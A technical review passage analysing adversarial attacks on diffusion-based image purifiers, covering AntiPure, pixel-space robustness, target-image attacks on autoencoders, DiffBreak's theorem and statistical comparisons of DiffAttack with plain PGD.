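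$$L_{\text{fre}} = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{patches}}\;\frac{4}{s^2}\sum_{m,n=s/2}^{s-1}\mathrm{DCT}(\hat{x}_0)_{m,n}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the patch width and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. Maximising the term adds fine detail to the image the purifier is heading towards. Because the formula averages the signed coefficients, it pushes every patch toward a similar pattern, and Yang and colleagues do see a regular grid.

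The time-step term exploits the step number that the network takes as input. The attack gives the network the same noisy image twice, once with the true step $t$ and once with a false step, usually 999, and makes the two predictions as similar as possible:

$$L_{\text{err}} = -\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t_{\text{err}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\rVert^2$$

At step 999 a normal input is almost pure noise, so the best prediction is close to the input itself. A network that responds in the same way at step 5 would treat parts of the picture as noise. The complete loss is

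$$L = L_{\text{ddpm}} + 0.5\,e^{\bar\alpha_t-1}L_{\text{fre}} + 0.5\,e^{L_{\text{err}}}$$

where $L_{\text{ddpm}}$ is the noise-prediction error. The attack draws $t$ only from the steps that the purifier runs.

#### What AntiPure achieved

Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on photos of 50 people from each of two face datasets. They perturbed the photos and purified them with GrIDPure, which replaces one long purification with many short ones. They then trained Stable Diffusion on the results with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new face from a few pictures. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which equals the usual 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

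The table shows FID (higher means more distortion) and the similarity between generated and real faces (lower is better for the person in the photo). Anti-DreamBooth is a perturbation designed against DreamBooth.

| Perturbation | FID, CelebA-HQ | Similarity, CelebA-HQ | FID, VGGFace2 | Similarity, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 77.51 | 0.656 | 83.90 | 0.592 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 78.84 | 0.642 | 90.29 | 0.594 |
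| Noise-prediction error on the purifier | 69.06 | 0.629 | 76.32 | 0.596 |
| With the frequency term | 65.69 | 0.625 | 74.90 | 0.564 |
| With the time-step term | 74.42 | 0.649 | 76.75 | 0.590 |
| AntiPure (both terms) | 81.15 | 0.611 | 90.77 | 0.548 |

AntiPure has the best value in every column, but its lead in FID is small. The noise-prediction error alone is no better than the older perturbations by FID, even though only it targets the purifier. Adding either guidance term alone raises FID only slightly or lowers it, while adding both raises it by 12 to 14 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the false time step changes the frequencies in the predicted noise and so makes the frequency term more effective.

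With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, AntiPure again had the highest FID and the lowest similarity on both datasets. The faces remained recognisable throughout but had speckles and patches of unnatural texture, which Yang and colleagues describe as enough for people to notice that an image is fake.

As the number of GrIDPure iterations rose from 10 to 40 on CelebA-HQ, the FID for Anti-DreamBooth fell from 124.62 to 77.30, which means the purifier was removing the perturbation. The FID for AntiPure rose from 54.45 to 78.21. We would expect this increase if AntiPure's perturbation does its damage through the purifier, but repeated purification might also degrade an unperturbed photo. The only clean baseline in the published comparison (FID 37.43, similarity 0.694) uses unpurified photos, so part of AntiPure's apparent effect may come from purification itself.

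GrIDPure also adds much weaker noise than DiffPure. Each iteration used only ten noising steps, which on the usual schedule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.04. This is about a seventh of DiffPure's and less than the perturbation's maximum of 0.063 per colour value. AntiPure also requires access to the purifier's weights, which is a normal assumption in tests of classifier defenses but a strong one for someone posting photos online.

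### Do pixel-space models resist these losses?

AntiPure's modest results fit Xue and Chen's broader claim that diffusion models are robust and that earlier attacks succeeded because of the encoders. Xue and Chen maximised the noise-prediction error on several latent and pixel models, had each model edit the perturbed images, and compared FID with and without the perturbation.

| Model | Where it adds noise | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 |
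|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent | 45 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Latent | 131 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 82 | 86 |

The latent models deteriorated badly, while the pixel models hardly changed. Xue and Chen attribute the difference to amplification, citing measurements in which the latent changed by up to ten times as much as the pixels. Pixel models have no such amplification, and they are trained to handle Gaussian noise much larger than the perturbation.

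The models also differ in training data, architecture and resolution, so the table alone does not prove that the encoder is responsible. The latent-space test by Yang and colleagues supports that explanation because it removed the encoder from the attack and kept the rest of Stable Diffusion. But the test limited the change in the latent to 16/255, and an encoder that amplifies the perturbation could produce a much larger change.

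Xue and Chen used their finding to build a purifier, PDM-Pure, from DeepFloyd IF. AdvDM at a budget of 16/255 raised the FID of edited images from 166 to 297. PDM-Pure lowered the FID to 161 and GrIDPure lowered it to 200, but it was still 300 after a purifier based on a latent model.

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025) replied in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier* with AtkPDM, an attack that targets the features inside the denoising network instead of its final noise prediction. A second component adjusts the adversarial image to keep it looking natural. They report that the attack disrupts editing with pixel models, including editing by SDEdit, and withstands common countermeasures.

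SDEdit adds noise to an image and then denoises it, as DiffPure does. The result is therefore relevant to purifiers, although editing may add more noise than purification. The internal differences that Yang and colleagues measured suggest why a loss on features might succeed where a loss on predictions fails. Perturbations change the features, even when most of the change disappears before the output, so an attacker has something to amplify.

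The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Xue and Chen showed that the existing losses fail on pixel models. In their reply, Shih and colleagues designed a new loss and refuted the stronger claim that pixel models are robust in general.

Earlier attacks on classifiers also gave reason to doubt that claim. DiffPure uses a pixel model, yet end-to-end attacks at 8/255 with an ordinary classification loss make the classifier mislabel more than half of the purified CIFAR-10 images. A small change in the purified image may be enough to cause a wrong label if the classifier is sensitive to it, and such a change would barely affect FID. A pixel model can therefore resist visible damage and still be a poor defense for a classifier.

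The results also limit the argument for short gradient paths, since an easy gradient helps little if the loss doesn't serve the attacker's goal. The noise-prediction loss has the shortest path of any purifier loss, a single network call, yet it hardly affects pixel models.

By 2026, researchers had turned to whether protective perturbations survive a purifier their designers did not anticipate. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested six protection methods, including AdvDM, on 2,100 editing tasks. They rebuilt the protected images with a diffusion model whose architecture differed from that of the model the perturbations targeted. This reduced the FID of the edited images by 50 to 70%, and ordinary editing then worked on the rebuilt images. The six methods did not include AntiPure or AtkPDM, so it remains open whether perturbations aimed at a pixel model would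 survive such a change of model. An attacker in a white-box test of a classifier defense does not face this problem, because they know the purifier in advance.

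## Pushing the purified image toward a different class

Under the deviated-reconstruction and noise-prediction losses, any damage to the purified image counts as success, but only some kinds of damage change its class. To target the class directly, an attacker can pick a picture of another class and optimise the perturbation until the generative model returns that picture. End-to-end PGD leaves the target class open and uses the classifier's gradient to move the purified image toward whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

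### Target images for autoencoders

Researchers first used target images in attacks on variational autoencoders (VAEs). Like a latent diffusion model, an autoencoder compresses an image into a latent with an encoder and rebuilds it with a decoder. In a VAE, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over latents instead of a single latent.

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, looked for a small distortion $d$ that makes the autoencoder turn an image $x$ into a completely different target image $x_{\text{tgt}}$. When they minimised the distance between the output and the target directly, the reconstruction only became blurry. They then matched the latents:

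$$\min_d\; \Delta\big(\mathcal{E}(x+d),\, \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{tgt}})\big) + C\lVert d\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the encoder and $C$ weights the penalty on distortion. The decoder's only input is the latent, so if the latents match, the outputs match too. $\Delta$ is the Euclidean distance for an ordinary autoencoder and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two Gaussians for a VAE.

A reconstruction has no clear point at which it becomes wrong, so Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 image pairs. They used MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Distortions small enough for an attack on a classifier left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Larger ones moved the output toward the target roughly in proportion to their size, until the latents essentially matched.

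They found the same proportionality in a classifier's raw scores. The final layer makes this harder to see because converting the scores to probabilities turns a steady change into a sudden jump. The label also changes as soon as another class has the highest score, whereas a target-image attack has to replace the whole picture.

Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) had more success in *Adversarial examples for generative models*. In their scenario, two people use a shared VAE to compress the pictures they send each other. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten that the receiver's decoder turns into a request for money. Kos et al. compared three losses, each combined with a penalty on the distance between the original image and the adversarial image $x^*$.

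The latent loss is the Euclidean distance between latents:

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \lVert \mathcal{E}(x^*) - \mathcal{E}(x_{\text{tgt}})\rVert$$

The reconstruction loss adapts the VAE's training loss to compare the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = D_{KL}\big(q(z|x^*)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big) + H(\hat{x}_{\text{tgt}}, \hat{x}^*)$$

The first term keeps the latent distribution $q(z|x^*)$ close to the standard distribution $p(z)$. The second is the cross-entropy between the reconstructions of the target and the adversarial image. For the third attack, Kos and colleagues trained a classifier on the latents and used an ordinary classification loss.

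To check the results automatically, they re-encoded each reconstruction and gave the new latent to that classifier. The table covers MNIST and a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE trained with an extra network that makes its outputs sharper. The success rates are averages over the 90 pairs of original and target digits.

| Loss | Reconstruction has the target class | Mean length of perturbation | Seconds per 1,000 images |
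|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, on the latent | 22% | 3.36 | 277 |
| Reconstruction | 76% | 3.68 | 734 |
| Latent | 76% | 2.96 | 236 |

The reconstruction and latent losses used the same target images, and their success rates were identical for every pair. Kos and colleagues expected this, although exact agreement between two different losses is surprising. The choice of target image mattered a lot. With one random image per class as the target, every attack aimed at a 0 succeeded and every attack aimed at an 8 failed. Zeros attacked using the 8 as the target never changed class, so the autoencoder probably rebuilt that 8 as an image the classifier labels as a zero.

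On SVHN, the latent loss was clearly better than the reconstruction loss. When the target was a zero, about 85 of 100 reconstructions looked convincingly like zeros with the latent loss, compared with about five with the reconstruction loss. This result fits the blurry outputs in the earlier paper. On photographs of faces, however, the reconstruction loss did slightly better.

The classification attack is the most relevant to purification. It reduced the latent classifier's accuracy to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and 1.98% for the other, but only 22% of the reconstructions took on the target class, and none did when the target was a 4. Kos and colleagues concluded that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model. However, their classifier took the latent as input, so the attack's gradient did not pass through the decoder. In purification, the classifier takes the finished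 image as input, so an end-to-end attack has to change that image.

These attacks also used larger perturbations than are usual against purifiers. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.105 on MNIST and 0.051 on SVHN. By comparison, a budget of 8/255 allows at most 0.031 if pixels range from 0 to 1. Random noise of similar size did not noticeably change the MNIST reconstructions, so the attack depended on the direction of the perturbation.

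Based on these results, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warned against assuming that a generative model makes a safe defense, since two early purifiers, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, use similar models to remove perturbations.

### The same loss on a diffusion purifier

On a diffusion purifier, the attacker would minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert P(x+\delta) - x_{\text{tgt}}\big\rVert^2$$

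within the perturbation budget, averaging over the purifier's noise. The gradient passes back through every denoising step, as in end-to-end PGD, but not through the classifier.

Latent matching has no good counterpart here. A VAE's encoder discards most of the image's detail, so an attacker can look for two different-looking images with nearly the same latent. DiffPure doesn't compress the image, and the closest thing to a latent is the noised image $x_{t^*}$. Matching its average to that of the target requires $x+\delta = x_{\text{tgt}}$, which means replacing the picture outright. Matching features inside the denoising network is more promising. The feature-based attack by Shih and colleagues disrupts image editing, but it is not designed to produce a chosen class.

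An accurate denoiser is also very hard to push toward an unrelated picture. Suppose that the original and the target are the only two natural images and that they differ by 0.5 at every colour value, on a scale from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they are then about 26 apart after DiffPure's noising. The attacker has to move the noised image past the midpoint, about 13 away, to make the target its more likely source. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 covers only 3.3, and the noise adds a random shift along the line between the two images with a standard deviation of just 0.32, so the denoiser would return the original practically every time. The perturbation alone could reach the midpoint only if the two images differed by no more than twice the perturbation limit, or 16/255, at each colour value.

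Real image distributions contain many pictures between these two, and an attacker who only wants a wrong label can aim for a nearby one, such as a cat whose face looks slightly more like a dog's. This is a good reason not to fix a target in advance. It also means that a successful attack with a distant target would be strong evidence of errors in the denoiser, since an accurate denoiser would prevent it.

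The closest published test comes from image editing. Xue and Chen tried two further attacks on pixel-space diffusion models: an improved targeted attack and the end-to-end version of PhotoGuard, which differentiates through the editing process to bring the result close to a chosen image. Neither worked, although they call the end-to-end attack the strongest available against latent diffusion models. They also say it is usually impractical to run. They judged success by the quality of the edited images and did not run a classifier on them.

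Yang and colleagues considered steering the purified photo into a chosen region, but judged the purifier's output too random and did not test the idea. Nobody appears to have published a test of a target-image loss on DiffPure or GDMP followed by a classifier.

### When purification changes the class by itself

A purifier sometimes changes the class of a clean image, and this tendency can help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues call this purification error and argue that more noise makes it more likely, because noise removes the large features that determine the class. The noise is meant to hide the adversarial perturbation, but a defender can't simply add more of it without increasing the risk of purification error.

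The one-pixel purifier shows how this affects an attack. Its two natural images have the values −1 and +1, and the purified value has the wrong sign whenever noise pushes the pixel past zero. The table gives the probability of a wrong sign for a clean image at +1 and for one that the attacker has lowered to 0.8.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | less than 0.01% | 0.07% |
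| 0.5 | 2.3% | 5.5% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| 2.0 | 30.9% | 34.5% |

This perturbation would be far too small to change the class without noise, but with noise it only has to make an existing error more frequent. The attacker gains most at a moderate noise level, since very heavy noise causes most of the errors regardless of the perturbation. If the perturbation is large enough to cross zero by itself, noise helps the defender. For example, an image lowered to −0.2 is misclassified in 79% of draws when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and in 58% when it is 1.0.

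The denoiser in this example makes the best possible estimate, so the errors don't come from a badly trained network. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model of images. In this model, a class determines large parts, such as a head and paws, and each part determines smaller ones, such as ears and eyes. The paper calculates the best possible denoising exactly. When the hierarchy has many levels, the probability of recovering the class drops suddenly at a certain amount of noise, while the probability of recovering small details declines gradually.

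They then noised and denoised 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each class, with a diffusion model that receives no class information. They compared the internal activations of a separate classifier, ConvNeXt, on each picture before and after this process. Activations in the early layers, which respond to fine details, changed gradually as the noise increased. The class scores stayed similar at first and then changed abruptly at about half the full diffusion time. Beyond that point, the diffusion model often built an object of a new class from pieces of the old one, such as a wolf with a leopard's eyes, nose and ears.

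DiffPure stops well before this point, at 0.15 of the full time on ImageNet. On the usual noise schedule, the noise is about half as large as the image signal there, and more than three times as large at the halfway point. The typical ImageNet picture should therefore keep its class. But Sclocchi and colleagues plotted the most common similarity among their pictures, which would not show a minority that changed class much earlier and would be easiest for an attacker.

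Clean accuracies reported by Kassis and colleagues give an idea of how large this minority is. When they purified each of 256 clean CIFAR-10 test images ten times with DiffPure, the majority label was correct for 91.02% of images, but all ten labels were correct for only 89.06%. The classifier therefore labelled five images correctly in most draws but got them wrong in at least one. Purification error on clean images thus accounts for a small part of an attack's success, though a perturbation can bring many more images close to the point where noise determines the label.

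How the purifier denoises also matters. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) compares removing all the noise in one step with the usual many small steps. A single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while many steps give a more realistic image but invent details, so the result can show something different from the original. A classifier recognised the blurry images more reliably. The paper's examples use much heavier noise than DiffPure does.

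A classifier can mislabel a purified clean image even if a person would see the same object as before. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that the images a diffusion model generates differ from those a classifier can recognise. The purifier can therefore change an image that the classifier would have labelled correctly into one that it mislabels. The paper warns that ordinary clean accuracy can miss this mismatch, and it tests purifiers on datasets other than the ones they were trained on.

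Pictures of text are especially difficult because their meaning depends on small strokes. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* measured five defenses on web-shop pages and on photographs that contain text. The accuracy lost on clean inputs depended on how the defense resized the image and how it combined several random purifications into one answer. Some purifiers shrink every input to 256 by 256 pixels, which can make small print unreadable before denoising begins.

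### How a classification loss reaches the purifier

End-to-end PGD uses no target image, but its gradient contains information about the purifier. For one fixed draw of the noise, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(P(x)),y\big) = J^{\top} g, \qquad J = \frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial x}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\hat{x}}L(F(\hat{x}),y)$$

where $\hat{x} = P(x)$ is the purified image. The vector $g$ points in the direction in which a change to the purified image would most increase the loss. The matrix $J$, the purifier's Jacobian, describes how small changes to the input appear in the purified image. Multiplying $g$ by $J^{\top}$ converts the change the attacker wants in the output into a change to the input.

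A singular value decomposition, which splits the Jacobian into separate directions, makes the two contributions visible:

$$J = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad J^{\top} g = \sum_i s_i\,(u_i^{\top} g)\; v_i$$

A small change to the input along $v_i$ becomes a change to the purified image along $u_i$, scaled by $s_i$. The attacker gets a large gradient along $v_i$ if the purifier passes the change on and the classifier responds to the result. If the purifier removes the change completely, $s_i$ is zero and $v_i$ contributes nothing to the gradient. If the purifier amplifies the change, as the one-pixel purifier does near the midpoint, even a weak response from the classifier can produce a large gradient.

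Two different failures fit this formula. In one, the purifier reproduces the input almost exactly and $J$ is close to the identity matrix, so the attack relies on the classifier's sensitivity to meaningless patterns. In the other, the classifier is perfect and $g$ points toward real images of another class, so the attack has to make the purifier produce one of them. Both raise the attack loss, so a higher loss alone does not show which failure occurred.

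### DiffBreak's theorem

Kassis and colleagues claim to have proved that gradient attacks mainly exploit the purifier, not the classifier. Their Theorem 3.1 describes end-to-end PGD as a search over the denoising network's parameters. In their notation, $\theta_x^t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$ when the input is $x$. The theorem states that the attack modifies these parameters to maximise the probability of a wrong label:

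$$\max_{\{\theta_x^t\}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_0 \sim P_{\theta_x}(x)}\big[\Pr(\neg y \mid \hat{x}_0)\big]$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the purified image and $\Pr(\neg y\mid\hat{x}_0)$ is the total probability that the classifier assigns to all classes except the correct one, $y$. The proof has four steps.

1. Kassis and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an average over every path the denoising could take. If $\tau$ is a complete path from the noised image to the purified one, and $p(\tau\mid x)$ is its probability density for the input $x$, then

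$$Q(x) = \int \Pr(\neg y\mid \hat{x}_0)\;p(\tau \mid x)\;d\tau$$

2. They differentiate with respect to $x$, assuming that everything is smooth enough. For a given path, the purified image is fixed, and so is the classifier's output. Only the path's probability depends on the input:

$$\nabla_x Q(x) = \int \Pr(\neg y\mid \hat{x}_0)\;\nabla_x\, p(\tau \mid x)\;d\tau$$

3. They then write the same average over the purifier's random noise $\omega$. The distribution of the noise does not depend on the input, so the derivative now applies to the purified image and the classifier's output. With $F_y$ for the probability given to the correct class,

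$$\nabla_x Q(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\nabla_x F_y(P(x,\omega))\big]$$

4. Averaging over several noise draws gives an estimate of this expectation, which is what an end-to-end attack with EOT already computes.

Step 2 describes the attack as raising the probability of denoising paths that end in a wrong label. Steps 3 and 4 show that ordinary PGD follows the same gradient. Kassis and colleagues infer that the attack makes the purifier generate adversarial images, and they base their argument against purifier losses on this.

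The calculation supports part of this, since an accurate classification gradient accounts for how the input affects every denoising step. But the theorem does not rule out that a separate loss could help an attack with few steps or noisy gradients.

The claim that the attack targets the purifier instead of the classifier does not follow. The network's weights never change. Kassis and colleagues define $\theta_x^t$ as notation for the network's dependence on its input, and they acknowledge in their proof sketch that the attacker does not modify the parameters explicitly. The attacker also cannot reach every output that different weights could produce. On CIFAR-10, the attacker controls 3,072 colour values within narrow limits, while the maximum in the theorem is taken over all the parameters of a network.

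*Watch the Watcher!* (2024) describes an attack that does change the weights. The attacker retrains the diffusion model before the defender installs it, so that any image containing a certain trigger pattern becomes adversarial during purification. On CIFAR-10 with one type of diffusion model, the trigger worked in about 10% of cases with the original weights and about 80% with the altered ones. The fault stays in the purifier for every later input, whereas a PGD perturbation affects only the image that contains it.

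The argument also works for preprocessors that have nothing to attack, such as a defense that only adds Gaussian noise to the image, $P(x,\omega)=x+\sigma\omega$. Each possible output has a probability density that depends smoothly on the input, so all four steps still hold. By the theorem, the attack would then be modifying the defense's parameters, even though the defense has none. If the classifier mislabels a small region near the image, the attacker shifts the distribution of noisy images over that region, and the resulting error is entirely due to the classifier.

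For a deterministic preprocessor such as a blurring filter, the density in step 2 does not exist in the ordinary sense, but the chain rule still gives the gradient as $J^{\top}g$. The output of any differentiable preprocessor changes with its input, so this dependence is not specific to diffusion models.

The classifier drops out of the derivative in step 2 because that step holds the purified image fixed, so the derivative acts on the purifier's probabilities. Step 3 holds the noise fixed instead, so the derivative passes through the classifier and the classifier's gradient $g$ appears. Both expressions equal the same vector, so the classifier's absence from the derivative in step 2 does not show that the attack ignores the classifier's flaws.

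Finally, $\Pr(\neg y\mid\hat{x}_0)$ comes from the classifier under attack, so the theorem concerns a shift toward images that this classifier mislabels. These may include ordinary-looking dogs with slightly unusual fur. The theorem does not establish that a person would also assign the purified images to another class.

### Was the purifier or the classifier fooled?

The standard definition of an adversarial example provides a way to settle the question. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) defines an image as adversarial if the classifier being defended disagrees with an ideal "ground truth" classifier that always recognises the real class. Researchers usually apply this definition to the image that enters the purifier, but they could also apply it to the one that leaves, using people or classifiers that played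 no part in the attack in place of the ideal classifier.

| What independent judges see in the mislabelled purified image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original class | The purifier kept the class and the classifier was fooled |
| The classifier's wrong class | The purifier produced an image of another class |
| No recognisable class, or several different ones | The purifier destroyed the evidence for the class |

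The test needs a baseline, since purification sometimes changes the class of clean images too. Researchers could purify the clean image with the same noise draws and count only the additional errors. They would also have to show judges a random selection of the mislabelled images, because a few striking examples could mislead. Human judges would be better than other classifiers because classifiers trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

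No such test on purified adversarial images from DiffPure or GDMP appears to have been published. Kassis and colleagues state in their paper's checklist that their work involved no human subjects. The nearest evidence comes from Kang and colleagues, who optimised adversarial images against DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, then tested them against DiffPure with two other classifiers, WideResNet-50-2 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S has a very different architecture.

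The table combines these results with the paper's main ImageNet results, where each attack had access to the classifier being tested. All figures are accuracies after purification.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.79% | 71.16% | 73.63% |
| Adjoint-method attack on ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 52.37% | 54.53% |
| DiffAttack on ResNet-50 | 28.13% | 37.28% | 39.62% |
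| Adjoint-method attack on the classifier tested | 40.93% | 44.39% | 43.18% |
| DiffAttack on the classifier tested | 28.13% | 31.25% | 32.81% |

The caption of the transfer results lists CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, but this is probably a mistake. The ResNet-50 figures are exactly the same as the main ImageNet results at 4/255, and Kang and colleagues used all three classifiers for ImageNet. If the caption is right, the comparison with direct attacks is not valid.

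DiffAttack keeps most of its strength when the classifier changes. In tests presumably run on ImageNet, images made for ResNet-50 lower the accuracy of both WideResNet-50-2 and DeiT-S by 34 points, compared with 40 and 41 points for direct attacks. About 84% of the damage therefore carries over to each model. For the adjoint-method attack, the share is 70% on WideResNet-50-2 and 63% on DeiT-S.

We would expect this if much of the damage were visible in the purified image and did not depend on ResNet-50's particular flaws. DiffAttack's larger share would also make sense, because its deviated-reconstruction loss does not involve the classifier. But DiffAttack also used better gradients, and a stronger attack can push an image further past the decision boundary, where other classifiers are more likely to agree on a wrong label.

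Adversarial images often fool other classifiers even without a purifier, so the results don't show that the purified images had changed class. The experiment lacks a comparison with unpurified images, which could be made by attacking ResNet-50 alone at the same budget and testing those images on the other two classifiers. If much less of the drop in accuracy carried over without DiffPure, the purifier would be the more likely source of the difference, and inspecting the purified images could then establish whether they still showed the original object.

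## Purifier losses and plain PGD compared with the same gradients

DiffAttack's own results can't show whether its purifier loss made it strong, because the attack also differed from earlier ones in other ways. Later plain attacks, which had no purifier loss, matched DiffAttack on robust accuracy in the standard CIFAR-10 test. One group also ran DiffAttack and a plain attack on the same corrected gradients and found no clear benefit from the loss.

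### Plain attacks at DiffAttack's level

At least four groups have attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with only a classification loss and come close to DiffAttack's result. Lee and Kim used PGD with their surrogate gradient, Li and colleagues used PGD with checkpointing, and Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack with their corrected gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) used AutoAttack's version of PGD with exact gradients.

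| Attack | Purifier loss | Images | Attack steps | Noise draws per step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack, 2023 | Yes | 512 stated, perhaps 64 | 100 | 20 | 46.88% |
| PGD with surrogate gradient, 2023 | No | 512 | 200 | 20 | 46.84% |
| PGD with checkpointing, 2024 | No | 512 | 200 | 20 | 45.83% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients, 2024 | No | 256 | 10 | 128 | 48.05% |
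| AutoAttack's PGD with exact gradients, 2026 | No | 510 | 100 | 20 | 45.69% |

The five figures span 2.4 percentage points. The standard error of a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which here is about 2.2 points for 512 images, 3.1 for 256 and 6.2 for 64. The table therefore gives no reason to rank these attacks. (Kassis and colleagues list 48.28% for the surrogate attack, whereas Lee and Kim give 46.84% in their main results. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.)

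The tests used different random images and sometimes different classifiers. Four of the figures are for WideResNet-28-10. Li and colleagues compare their result with earlier figures for the larger WideResNet-70-16, so they probably used that classifier. Its accuracy was 45.31% under DiffAttack, again almost the same, but 51.13% under the surrogate attack.

The plain attacks did not need more computation to match the attacks with purifier losses. Kassis and colleagues purified each image 1,280 times during their ten-step attack, compared with 2,000 times for one run of DiffAttack. More computation also did not strengthen the attack by Li and colleagues any further. Robust accuracy was 45.64% when they doubled the number of noise draws and 46.16% when they doubled the number of steps.

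In the MEFA paper's test on 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, plain PGD with exact gradients reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 24% with ResNet-50 and 33% with WideResNet-50-2. DiffAttack had reduced it to 28.13% and 31.25%, respectively. These differences, too, could be due to chance.

The agreement is weaker when the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.5. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 64.06%, compared with 79.45% for the surrogate attack and 70.00% for plain PGD with exact gradients. The gap between DiffAttack and plain PGD could be chance if DiffAttack's figure comes from only 64 images. Plain PGD may also have been poorly tuned for this budget, since the MEFA experiments focused on the maximum norm. Still, the evidence that plain attacks match DiffAttack comes mainly from maximum-norm tests, and nobody appears to have published a Euclidean test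 that gives both attacks the same gradients.

### The direct comparison

Kassis and colleagues reimplemented DiffAttack on top of their gradient code and compared it with plain AutoAttack, giving both attacks the same budget and up to 100 iterations. They used 256 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, they attacked WideResNet-70-16, averaging gradients over ten purifications and counting errors over ten. On ImageNet, they attacked DeiT-S, averaging gradients over 16 purifications and counting errors over eight.

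The last column shows the difference between the two attacks divided by its standard error, calculated as if each attack had run on its own random sample of 256 images.

| Defense and dataset | Count | DiffAttack | Plain AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Majority of 10 | 39.45% | 39.45% | Neither | 0 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Majority of 10 | 14.45% | 16.80% | DiffAttack, by 6 images | 0.7 |
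| DiffPure, ImageNet | Majority of 8 | 42.21% | 32.81% | Plain, by 24 images | 2.2 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 15.63% | 17.19% | DiffAttack, by 4 images | 0.5 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Worst of 10 | 3.91% | 7.03% | DiffAttack, by 8 images | 1.6 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | Worst of 8 | 25.00% | 21.09% | Plain, by 10 images | 1.1 |

Only the majority-vote gap on ImageNet exceeds the usual threshold of about two standard errors, and there the purifier loss made the attack weaker. This gap could still be due to chance. If all six true differences were zero and the tests were independent, at least one gap this large would appear about 15% of the time.

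These standard errors are probably too large, because both attacks ran on the same images. A paired test would use the number of images that only one of the attacks broke. On ImageNet, a net difference of 24 images would be significant unless the attacks' results differed on about 150 or more of the 256 images, which is unlikely. On GDMP, the six-image lead under majority vote would be significant only if the results differed on those six images and no others. The paper doesn't give results for individual images, so readers can't run this test.

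Kassis and colleagues acknowledge that the GDMP result could indicate a small advantage for DiffAttack, but argue that the ImageNet result refutes this. The ImageNet test used DiffPure with a different classifier, so it doesn't rule out an advantage on GDMP. DiffAttack led on GDMP under both counts, and one might expect losses on intermediate states to help most there, because GDMP runs 144 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, compared with DiffPure's 100. A small benefit on guided or repeated purification therefore remains possible.

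Testing for such a benefit would require a larger sample. If the two attacks disagreed on 15% of images, detecting a true difference of three percentage points with 80% probability would require about 1,300 images. The MEFA paper reports 18 minutes per image for its exact-gradient attack on DiffPure, so running each attack on all 1,300 images would take about 16 days on the same hardware.

### When an attack may stop

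In the direct comparison, the code tested ten purifications at every iteration and ended the attack as a success once most of them led to a wrong label. This gave the attacker up to 100 chances to get a wrong majority by luck.

Suppose an image fools the classifier in 30% of purifications. A vote over ten purifications then has at least six errors about 4.7% of the time. If the image stays at this level for 100 iterations and every vote uses new noise, the attack has about a 99% chance of recording at least one success. A defender who later purified the image ten more times would usually get the correct label.

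The same rule applied to both attacks, so it doesn't obviously favour either one, but it probably makes the majority-vote figures lower than a fresh test of the final images would give. It may also partly explain what happened when Kassis and colleagues increased the number of purifications from 10 to 128, both for the gradient and for the vote. Majority-vote robustness against plain AutoAttack rose from 39.45% to 47.72% for DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% for GDMP. They take this as evidence that larger votes protect better, since the attack also had better gradients. But an attack is also very unlikely to win a vote over 128 purifications by chance.

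The MEFA paper separates the attack from the test for this reason. It saves the adversarial images, then purifies each one either once or 50 times. With 50 purifications, it averages the classifier's scores over the purified copies, which gives more stable results. In three trials on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

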